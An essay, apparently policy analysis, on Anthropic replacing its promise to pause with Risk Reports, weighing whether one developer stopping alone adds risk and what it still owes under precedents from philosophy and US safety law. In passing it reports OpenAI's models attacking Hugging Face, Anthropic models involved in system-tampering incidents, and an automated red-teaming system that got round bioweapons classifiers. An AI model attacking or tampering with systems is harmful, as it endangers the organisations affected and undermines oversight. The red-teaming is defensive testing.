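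Early notice also helps, because it lets people make other plans. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly ignoring the policy. But the notice came too late for anyone who had already taken a job or dropped a campaign because of the promise. Thomas also says staff could follow early discussions of something like the new approach from January 2025, 13 months before the public learned of it. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy during that time.

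Karnofsky thinks critics are applying the wrong standard. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he always saw the policy as a "v1" that Anthropic would improve, and is frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". Other projects he worked on had changed almost completely, and he would never have agreed to limit changes in this one to details. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, because he worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes.

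He is right that a company should be able to correct a bad policy. But he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as binding. D'Cruz and Kalef would say the company should have published a less ambitious policy like that, or at least stated clearly which parts it was only promising to try. Habryka makes a similar distinction. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

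Karnofsky could defend the ambitious version by its effects, since he believes it led Anthropic to build better defences against misuse than it otherwise would have. D'Cruz and Kalef allow a parent to promise to catch a child who will not otherwise jump from a burning building, even if the evidence suggests that the catch might fail. That exception gives Karnofsky little support, because the child has no safer choice and the parent promises for her sake. People who trusted Anthropic could have pressed harder for regulation or worked elsewhere, and the company benefited when they did not.

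## The argument that one company stopping alone would add risk

A developer may be to blame for lacking a safeguard and still have good reason not to stop, if stopping would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic relied mainly on this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It wrote that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which depends on every leading developer. Anthropic argued that if one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

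### How stopping alone could backfire

Suppose a cautious company stops training more capable models and its rivals do not. Customers who want the best model go elsewhere, and some researchers follow them. After a year or two, the company no longer has models as advanced as the ones it worries about, so its safety research falls behind the risks those models pose.

A company that stops alone may also lose influence over its rivals. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who attributes to the company the blunter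 claim that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei contradicts this in a footnote to his own essay, where he says that a company that isn't leading can still influence others for the better, though less strongly.

Stopping alone would probably take time to damage a company's safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but makes sense now. If he is right, a company that stopped today could learn a great deal from the models it already has. Its research would suffer only if the stop lasted long enough for rivals' models to become very different from its own.

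Karnofsky mainly worries that a pause would look like a false alarm. He expects the evidence of danger to remain ambiguous for a long time. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that paused during that time would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. If people dismissed the pause, they might also ignore a later warning backed by better evidence.

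### Comparing the risks

Stopping reduces the total risk only if

risk removed from the company's own systems > risk added through other companies.

Suppose the company's systems carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' systems carry 6%. Stopping cuts the company's share to 0.5% rather than zero, because people still use its existing models and thieves could still steal them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much of the total risk depends on the rivals.

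| What happens | Own risk | Rivals' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company carries on | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| It stops, and rivals become slightly more dangerous | 0.5% | 7% | 7.5% |
| It stops, and rivals become much more dangerous | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| It stops, and rivals become more careful | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

The company removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, so stopping helps as long as the rivals' risk stays below 7.5%. (Adding the risks together slightly overstates the total, because both catastrophes could happen, but correcting for this would not change the order.)

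This argument is about the consequences of stopping, not the developer's ability to keep its commitment, so the developer has to support it with evidence about its rivals. If the rivals all agreed to stop tomorrow, the missing safeguard would be just as hard to build, but the argument for carrying on would disappear. If anything, the missing safeguard is a reason to stop, since a company without it probably has more dangerous systems and removes more risk by stopping. If the company's own risk were 6% and stopping cut it to 1%, the risk from rivals would have to rise by more than five percentage points to make stopping harmful.

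The risk also depends on how long the company stops. Rivals gain little if it stops for a few weeks, but may overtake it if it stops for several years. Anthropic evidently thought that the benefits of delaying its next model by six weeks outweighed the risks, although its rivals had not promised to do the same. A sound argument against stopping for years may therefore not justify refusing to stop for two months.

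In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives a starker version of the argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone seems to lower the chance that things go well.

However, Anthropic could carry on and still lose the race. If it had a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome would be

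1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60% ≈ 67%.

Its advantage over stopping would then be about seven points instead of 20. Even that would disappear if Anthropic's absence made the race calmer and raised the chance of a good outcome under its rivals from 60% to 67%.

### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured the quantities in this comparison. The main section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". That is understandable, since nobody knows how to calculate these risks precisely, but "low" could mean 2% or 0.2%.

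Some people at Anthropic have estimated the total risk from AI. RogerDearnaley recalls Amodei repeatedly putting the chance of a disastrous outcome at about 15–25%. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%. These are personal estimates of the total risk, and they don't show how much each company contributes or how the risk would change if one company stopped.

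Companies know even less about their rivals. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He uses this to argue against a promise to pause whenever rivals cannot show that they are being careful. But it also weakens the case for carrying on, because if Anthropic doesn't know how dangerous its rivals are now, it can hardly be confident about how much more dangerous they would become if it stopped.

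The company also judges for itself whether stopping alone would add risk, and it has a financial interest in continuing. Karnofsky replies that many people at Anthropic are sincerely trying to reduce risk, and that flexibility lets them respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. He has a private document describing when he thinks a company should pause alone, but he doubts he could turn it into a reliable rule.

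That may be a good reason not to write a rigid rule in advance, but the company is still not a neutral judge. Sincere people can overestimate how much the world needs their employer to win. Karnofsky could let others test his judgement by publishing the document, which he says he may adapt for the public. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether his conditions for a pause are demanding or nearly impossible to meet.

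### Pressure not to find a danger

Another argument for the rewrite is that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to assess its own models honestly. The company decided whether they had crossed a threshold, and could be forced to stop if they had. Karnofsky says announcing that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little obvious benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself, but doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

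A restaurant has a similar problem if it must close for a year whenever its own chef reports mice, because even an honest chef has little reason to look for them. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically having to stop, so Karnofsky expects its reports to be more candid.

There is some evidence that he was right. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, after such a finding no longer obliged it to stop. However, its models had improved a great deal since February and the company had reworded the threshold, so the end of that obligation may not explain the finding.

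Anthropic could have kept its promise to stop and let an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold, since the promise gave the company reasons not to look for evidence of this itself. Karnofsky points out that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because they must have access to very sensitive information but few close ties to Anthropic's staff. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such reviewers by committing to work with them. The new policy as first published required an outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund compare this to letting Anthropic grade its own homework.

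Williams and Freund reduce Anthropic's choice to three options:

- Keep the promise and pause if the safeguards are not ready, at the cost of falling behind.
- Keep the promise but use the escape clause to carry on, which would tempt the company to understate the danger it was adding.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures, such as Risk Reports.

They prefer the last of these. But their objection to the escape clause also applies to it, because the new policy still lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by how little it adds to the risk others create. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies on this reasoning, which is a useful check but doesn't remove the temptation to use it.

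The list also leaves out more limited promises. For example, a company could promise to stop for up to six months if a safeguard was late, and to publish its reasons before starting again. It would run much less risk of falling permanently behind, and rivals and governments would have that time to respond. Anthropic's delay in November was roughly this kind of stop, although the company had not promised it beforehand.

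### An excuse for every company

If Anthropic can refuse to stop because its rivals won't, so can each of its rivals. thezvi worries that this argument will become "a basically universal excuse to go forward", however great the danger. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about this, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse.

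Suppose that four companies each pose a 2% risk, for a total of 8%. Each believes that if it stopped alone, its own risk would fall to 0.5% but the others' combined risk would rise from 6% to 8%, bringing the total to 8.5%. All four therefore continue, and the total stays at 8%. If they had all stopped, each company's risk would have been 0.5% and the total 2%.

These four companies are unlikely all to be right that stopping alone would add risk, though the argument isn't wrong just because several companies can use it. When one company stops, its customers and staff may move to the others, and some of the risk may move with them. If the others are equally careful, their risk should rise by at most about the 1.5 points that the first company gave up, leaving the total roughly where it was. For the total to rise, the work generally has to move to less careful companies, or the world has to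 lose safety research that nobody else would do. The four companies can't all be more careful than their rivals, though each may believe that it is.

A company that relies on this argument should therefore explain why it is the exception. Anthropic can point to its published risk assessments and its safeguards against weapons misuse. Those are relevant, but a rival could cite examples of its own, and neither company can easily inspect the other's unpublished work.

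### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in which two suspects would both do better if neither confessed, but each does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. On this view, AI companies would all prefer to slow down together, but none dares to go first.

Karnofsky rejects the comparison to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This alone doesn't prove his point, because a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma also takes advantage of the other's silence. The race would be different if some company preferred racing even when everyone else was ready to slow down. Karnofsky seems to have such companies in mind, since he also says he does not see the race as a coordination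 problem. He chooses not to name them, so his claim is hard to check.

Anthropic describes the situation differently in the policy that Karnofsky helped to write, saying that "a collective action problem" led it to change its approach. That phrase usually describes people who would all gain from acting together but have reasons not to act alone. If it fits this case, a credible agreement might persuade Anthropic's rivals to slow down. On Karnofsky's account, at least one rival would refuse any agreement and only a law could stop it, though he allows that this could change.

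Either view gives Anthropic a reason to press governments for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument required.

### Would a pause persuade anyone?

The comparison of risks changes if one company's stop leads others to slow down. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have led others to act. They expect a much weaker response to a Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and releases the model anyway. A company that gives up months of revenue is less likely to be bluffing than one that only publishes a warning.

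Karnofsky answers that people listen most to a company that is winning. He compares the race to a game in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. Once a company has paused and fallen behind, its rivals may assume it wants a slowdown because it can no longer win. Oliver Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, partly agrees. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he says that stopping because of the old policy would make the company look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back.

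This is a good argument against pausing after falling behind, but it applies less well to a company that is ahead. The leader can stop briefly while it still has a lead, invite its rivals to stop too, and resume if they refuse.

A pause could be worth trying even if it would probably fail. Return to the company that faces a total risk of 8% if it carries on and 8.5% if it stops and nobody follows. Suppose that a pause might instead persuade its rivals to slow down and cut their risk to 3%, for a total of 3.5%. If p is the chance that this happens, the expected total after stopping is

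3.5p + 8.5(1 − p) = 8.5 − 5p.

This is less than 8% when p is greater than 0.1, so a 10% chance of persuading the others would be enough to break even. The company would need a higher chance if a failed pause made people less willing to believe a later one, as Karnofsky fears. Still, a pause would not necessarily be a mistake just because it would probably achieve nothing.

The response to Anthropic's six-week delay offers a little evidence. Critics mostly doubted the company's motives and did not accuse it of hysteria. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one group of models and was calling the usual gap before the next one a pause. Trent had already complained in September that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competition. These objections concern a short delay that nobody can check. A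 longer stop that outsiders could verify would be much harder to explain as a publicity exercise, because the company would lose some of its lead.

Critics also ask why Anthropic did not openly use its escape clause. Karnofsky concedes that this would not "obviously" have been the wrong decision, despite his worries about how rivals would react. Anthropic could use the clause only in response to a less careful rival, an advantage the new policy lacks. As thezvi points out, Anthropic may now cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else does, when it cannot claim that others have already created most of the risk.

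### Calls for a joint slowdown

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown "looked like an alternative". A few weeks later, thezvi quoted the commentator davidad, who thought a multilateral agreement was no longer plausible and racing had become the right choice. Events since July have made that view harder to defend.

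After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Amodei concluded in a September essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to Trent. Amodei also proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI followed. A White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry.

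On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that included a limit on how fast AI systems could build their own successors. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. A company that paused now would be less likely to look deluded than one that paused in February, since the heads of its main rivals have said publicly that the industry should slow down.

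However, some of the promised steps have proved harder in practice than agreeing with an essay. thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Google does not seem to have slowed down at all. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic.

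OpenAI delayed its own training and releases several times in 2026, so Anthropic probably lost less ground to it by waiting six weeks than it would have a year earlier. RogerDearnaley thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. That makes it hard to argue that a delay of a few weeks or months would add more risk than it removed. But the competitive argument against a stop of several years is still strong, because neither OpenAI nor Google has shown any sign of joining one.

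Anthropic itself is also improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to a METR estimate reported by WPXI. A month's delay would therefore mean losing roughly twice as much progress as before. But rivals have to keep up with that progress, so a slowdown at Anthropic might also relieve some of the pressure on them.

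The law Amodei wants would require all American developers to stop under the same rules, which would largely remove the need to guess how American rivals would respond. The remaining competitive worry would be developers abroad. Chinese companies are close enough behind that, even with a national law, people could still disagree about a stop lasting years.

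## What a developer still owes when it cannot keep a safety promise

When a developer cannot provide a promised safeguard, or has a sound reason to go ahead without it, the people it promised to protect still lack the protection. Moral philosophers and safety regulators have both considered what a promiser should do for people in this position, and their answers have much in common.

### What remains of the promise

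In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross wrote that it may be right to break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress. But he thought the promise still counts for something, so the person who breaks it should feel some compunction and has a duty to "make up somehow to the promisee" for breaking it.

Ross also discussed someone who promises to return a book, packs it carefully and posts it, but the book never arrives. Ross does not blame him, and even thinks he deserves more praise than a careless sender whose parcel gets through. But the careful sender still has to send another copy, which Ross takes to show that he has not yet done his duty. A developer that works hard on a promised safeguard and fails is in a similar position. Its efforts may spare it blame, but people still lack the protection it promised.

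Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two duties conflict, the one we don't act on does not disappear, and that we can reasonably regret not acting on it even if we chose correctly. In *Moral Luck* (1976), he described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander and may want to do something for the family. Other people will try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted their comfort too easily.

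Williams was mainly concerned with what people feel, and it is debatable whether the lorry driver owes the family anything. There is a stronger case that someone who has made a promise owes something, because he invited others to count on him. Accepting "ought implies can" does not remove this debt, as Vranas allows.

Suppose a plumber promises to mend an elderly couple's boiler before a freezing weekend, but on Thursday her supplier tells her the part will not arrive until Monday. She should ring the couple at once, while they can still arrange to stay with their daughter, and tell them what went wrong. If she has electric heaters, she should lend them. She might also take something off the bill. An AI developer that cannot keep a safety promise could likewise warn the people affected early, explain what went wrong, help limit the harm and offer some compensation.

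| What the promiser still owes | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| Warning | Tell governments, staff and the public as soon as it expects to miss the safeguard, and before it trains the model |
| Explanation | Name the measures it cannot carry out, say what each would need, and let outsiders check |
| Nearest achievable substitute | Install the parts of the safeguard that it can, and limit the danger in other ways, such as running the model only on isolated machines or for very few customers |
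| Repair | Help to pay for developing the missing protection, help people who relied on the promise, and accept liability for harm |

A developer that cannot keep a safety promise owes a substitute that serves the same purpose. If a plumber cannot fix a couple's heating as promised, providing heaters would keep them warm, but sending a daily letter about the temperature of their house would not. Making up for a broken promise is also harder for a developer than for a plumber, because nobody can compensate the victims of a global catastrophe afterwards. A developer therefore has to do most of this work before anyone is harmed.

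### Cars that nobody could yet build

Safety laws sometimes require equipment that does not exist. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, though they did not yet have the technology to do so. Carmakers could not legally sell cars that failed the standard, so the law resembled a safeguard-or-stop commitment, except that the companies had not volunteered for it.

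Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standard for one year if a company showed that effective technology was not available in time. EPA also had to find that all good-faith efforts had failed to meet the standard and that a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. It could not grant a suspension if a National Academy of Sciences study indicated that the technology was available. If EPA did suspend the standard, it had to impose interim limits requiring the greatest reduction that available technology could achieve, with some allowance for cost.

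Several carmakers applied in 1972, and EPA refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency. The court agreed that the companies had to prove the technology was unavailable. But they had produced test results to support their claim, and EPA had rejected it by adjusting those results using its own assumptions. The court held that EPA then had to show its method was reliable.

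The court also reasoned that wrongly refusing a suspension could halt car production and put many people out of work, whereas wrongly granting one would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year, while the interim limits still forced some improvement. EPA granted the suspension in April 1973, with stricter interim limits in California than elsewhere. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters, but Congress and EPA allowed further delays, and the original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide did not take effect until 1980 and 1981.

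This comparison favoured the carmakers because a year's delay would do limited harm. Wrongly allowing a company to build a dangerous AI model could do far more damage, some of it irreversible. The court's reasoning therefore supports asking a developer for stronger proof than the carmakers had to give.

### "Meet the standard of the law or be closed down"

Union Electric ran three coal-fired power stations around St Louis. In 1972, EPA approved a Missouri plan that limited their sulphur dioxide emissions. Two years later, the agency told the company that it was exceeding the limits. Union Electric asked the courts to review EPA's approval of the plan, arguing that, for technological and economic reasons, it could not meet the limits.

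The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976) that EPA could not reject a state's air pollution plan for being infeasible. Congress had meant to force companies to develop controls that seemed infeasible at the time. The Court quoted a Senate report, which said that existing polluters should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down". The ruling is compatible with "ought implies can", because the owner of a power station that cannot run cleanly can still shut it.

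Companies could argue elsewhere that a limit was infeasible. They could push for looser limits while the state was writing its plan, or ask the state for a variance, an exemption from the usual rule. EPA could also consider a company's difficulties when it set a compliance deadline. A company that thought a limit impossible therefore had good reason to say so before the state adopted it. An AI developer writes its own commitments, so it has even less excuse for staying silent before it adopts them.

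Justice Powell agreed with the decision but disliked its implications. He pointed out that cutting off a city's electricity could harm people's health more than the pollution did, and he believed Congress would have weighed the harms differently if it had foreseen this. His worry resembles the argument that a developer might do more harm by stopping than by carrying on. But he did not suggest that the power company should decide the question for itself.

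### Guardrails and harnesses

Under American workplace safety law, an employer accused of breaking a safety standard can defend itself by proving that the required measure was technologically or economically infeasible in the circumstances, or would have made the necessary work infeasible. But it must also prove that it used an alternative form of protection or that no feasible alternative existed. If a construction company could not fit a guardrail and its workers had no harnesses or nets, for example, it would have to prove that those were infeasible too.

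The commission that hears these cases once expected the government to prove that a feasible alternative existed. A federal appeals court rejected this in *Brock v. Dun-Par Engineered Form Co.* (1988) and put the burden of proof on the employer. The commission adopted that rule in 1991. This seems fair, because the employer knows its own site best and is asking for an exception.

An employer that expects to miss a deadline can apply for a temporary variance. A separate defence covers employers who claim that obeying the rule would be more dangerous than breaking it.

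| Excuse | What the company must show | What it must do in the meantime | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act suspension | Technology not available in time; EPA must also be satisfied about good faith and the public interest | Meet interim limits based on the best available technology | One year |
| Infeasibility defence | Measure infeasible in the circumstances | Use alternative protection if any is feasible | None fixed |
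| Temporary variance | Not enough skilled staff, equipment or building time to comply by the date | Take all available steps to protect workers, and follow a plan for complying as soon as practicable | One year at most, with up to two renewals of 180 days each |
| Greater-hazard defence | Complying more dangerous than not complying; a variance unavailable or inappropriate | Use other protection if any is available | None fixed |

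An employer that uses the greater-hazard defence has to show that the rule has dangerous side effects, that it could not protect its workers in some other way, and that it had a good reason for not asking the regulator first. A developer that says stopping would make the world more dangerous is making a similar claim, so it should have to meet similar requirements.

These rules are an imperfect guide to voluntary promises. All carmakers faced the same emission standard, so one that waited for better technology did not have to compete with others selling dirtier cars. A developer that stops alone has no such protection, which makes its promise more costly to keep but does not make keeping it any less possible.

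An AI developer can change its own safety policy and judge its own excuse for breaking it, whereas a carmaker could do neither under the Clean Air Act. The developer therefore has reason to explain itself more fully, because no regulator will examine its evidence, and no one else will unless the developer arranges it.

Companies gain trust from their safety promises and can reasonably be expected to do something in return. But a developer that promised nothing would owe no explanation for failing to deliver. This may seem unfair to companies that make promises, and demanding standards might discourage them from making any. Governments could reduce the unfairness by requiring the same explanations from every developer.

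### Anthropic's replacements

Anthropic has replaced its general promise to stop with Risk Reports, a list of safety goals (the Frontier Safety Roadmap), recommendations to the industry and some conditions on going ahead with high-risk models.

Anthropic provides warning and explanation through its Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They must cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Anthropic must say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes the world would be nearly as dangerous without them because of its rivals' models. It must also discuss whether it is meeting its own recommendations to the industry and report any Roadmap goals it has missed. If it uses its rivals' risks to justify proceeding when industry-wide risk is high, it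 must also set out the benefits of proceeding.

Anthropic gave its warning in good time, since it changed the policy before finding that any of its models required security against theft by states. Its explanation was weaker, because the announcement did not show which SL4 measures the company could not use. An employer pleading infeasibility has to show this.

The substitutes for SL4 are also hard to assess. Anthropic promises security research and closer record-keeping at the AI research threshold. These may well make theft harder, but the company does not say how much protection they provide or which attackers they should stop. The carmakers' interim limits had to be as strict as available technology allowed, whereas Anthropic's firm minimum is the ASL-3 protection it already had.

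Anthropic's security improvements may also come later than the models they should protect. The October 2026 revision of its Roadmap says AI might dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal, completing a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements, is not due until 1 July 2027. An employer with a temporary variance has to protect its workers while it catches up, and Anthropic likewise needs interim protection for any model with this capability that arrives before July.

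Version 3 of the policy has one provision for keeping up with better practice. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, and could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Outside the cases where the policy requires delay, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. By comparison, an employer who claims the infeasibility defence must do more than consider providing a harness.

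Anthropic's public recommendations and lobbying are closer to repair. A company that cannot provide a protection alone can sensibly make amends by helping to create laws or public programmes that do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that US law require leading developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Amodei's November proposals go further and include limits on the speed of AI development.

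Critics doubt that Anthropic's lobbying always helps. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied by listing other choices Anthropic had made, including its support for California's AI safety law and for export controls. thezvi accepts that these choices involved considerable sacrifices. They are evidence of good faith, but a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would still leave the public with less protection.

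### The Roadmap's first months

Anthropic says that it "will openly grade" its progress towards the Roadmap's non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording and deadlines of goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped, so readers can compare what it set out to do with what it did.

| Goal | First deadline | Outcome by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
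| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| List the components, costs and timelines of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September; "broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built, and in use on live output |
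| Check systematically that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution, a published statement of its intended values | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
| Find ways round the weapons safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

Anthropic met most of these goals on time or nearly so. The last one is the easiest to judge because the company published a comparison between an automated system and people who had earned rewards for finding ways round its biological-weapons classifiers. The test covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took a day or two each time, whereas the human testers had weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the test itself, but outsiders at least know what it measured.

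The Roadmap states that Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Yet infeasibility was one of the company's reasons for changing SL4 from a requirement to a recommendation. A company that took this aim seriously would keep a standard it had failed to meet and admit the failure, because it would not consider its own inability a sufficient reason to lower the standard.

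When Anthropic missed its May deadline for studying a secure research environment, it said that it had moved people to more urgent security improvements. It did not say that it had been unable to meet the deadline. Moving them may have been a good decision, but outsiders cannot easily tell a change of priorities from a failure to deliver.

The retired goal is a mixture of both. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data regularly against Claude's constitution. It stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Learning that a safeguard adds little is a fair reason to drop it. But Anthropic also admitted that it had not tested its arguments about Claude's values as extensively as it had intended, and it gave no evidence that this testing was unnecessary. It then retired the whole goal while it considered what to do next, keeping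 only a plan to publish updates to the constitution. That looks more like the kind of change the company hoped to avoid.

The postponed study had a more encouraging result. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it decided to finish the study anyway. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, although it had done little of the project's work on physical security. It now planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running a finished model in isolation is easier than training one, as RAND's work on secure data centres also suggests. Still, the company learned more about what was feasible by trying than it could have from its first discussions.

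### Grading its own work

Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. thezvi makes the same complaint about the arguments the policy requires before Anthropic proceeds: "They decide what is a good argument." A carmaker in the same position would have written the emission standard, tested its own cars and granted itself the suspension.

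Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company now tells the public much more than it did. Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer explains in such a structured way why it decided to proceed, and they value the reports for covering internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. A company that published nothing would be harder to criticise, because nobody would know which goals it had missed.

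Self-reporting can also uncover real faults. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several breaches of its own policy, including a round of tests that it completed three days late. It then extended the interval between these tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. An outside examiner might have agreed, but people are right to be wary when a company misses a deadline and then gives itself a longer one.

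The Risk Reports have sometimes contained unwelcome news. The second, published in August 2026, raised Anthropic's rating of the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent security incidents involving its own models. The report also includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments, but this is hardly an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

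Outside reviews have been the best guide to how far readers can rely on the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found its evidence on automated research inadequate, but Anthropic's policy did not require that review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores on various capability tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling. METR concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted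 in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This criticism is serious because a warning that understates the danger fails in its main purpose. It also concerns the capability that would once have required security against theft by states. However, METR could make the criticism only because Anthropic had invited it in and given it what METR called unprecedented access. A company that wanted to hide the acceleration would probably not have done that.

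Readers still could not check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made checking harder. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also help other companies go faster. The risk of helping other companies is a good reason to redact the details if they really would speed up the race. Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason, since a company that has asked the public to accept reports in place of a promise should expect those reports to put it at some commercial disadvantage.

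The extra reporting is an improvement and partly meets the duties to warn and explain, but it does much less to replace the missing safeguard. A candid report that the weights are vulnerable would not make them safer unless it led someone to act. Employers who plead infeasibility have to give an explanation and provide whatever protection is feasible, and a developer should do the same.

Anthropic could also make its goals firmer without promising anything it cannot do. Williams and Freund suggest that it commit to a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap, and require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. A company controls its own budget and approvals, so it could hardly plead infeasibility if it broke these commitments. Anthropic could also ask an outside reviewer to judge whether a goal had become unnecessary or the company had simply failed to meet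 it.

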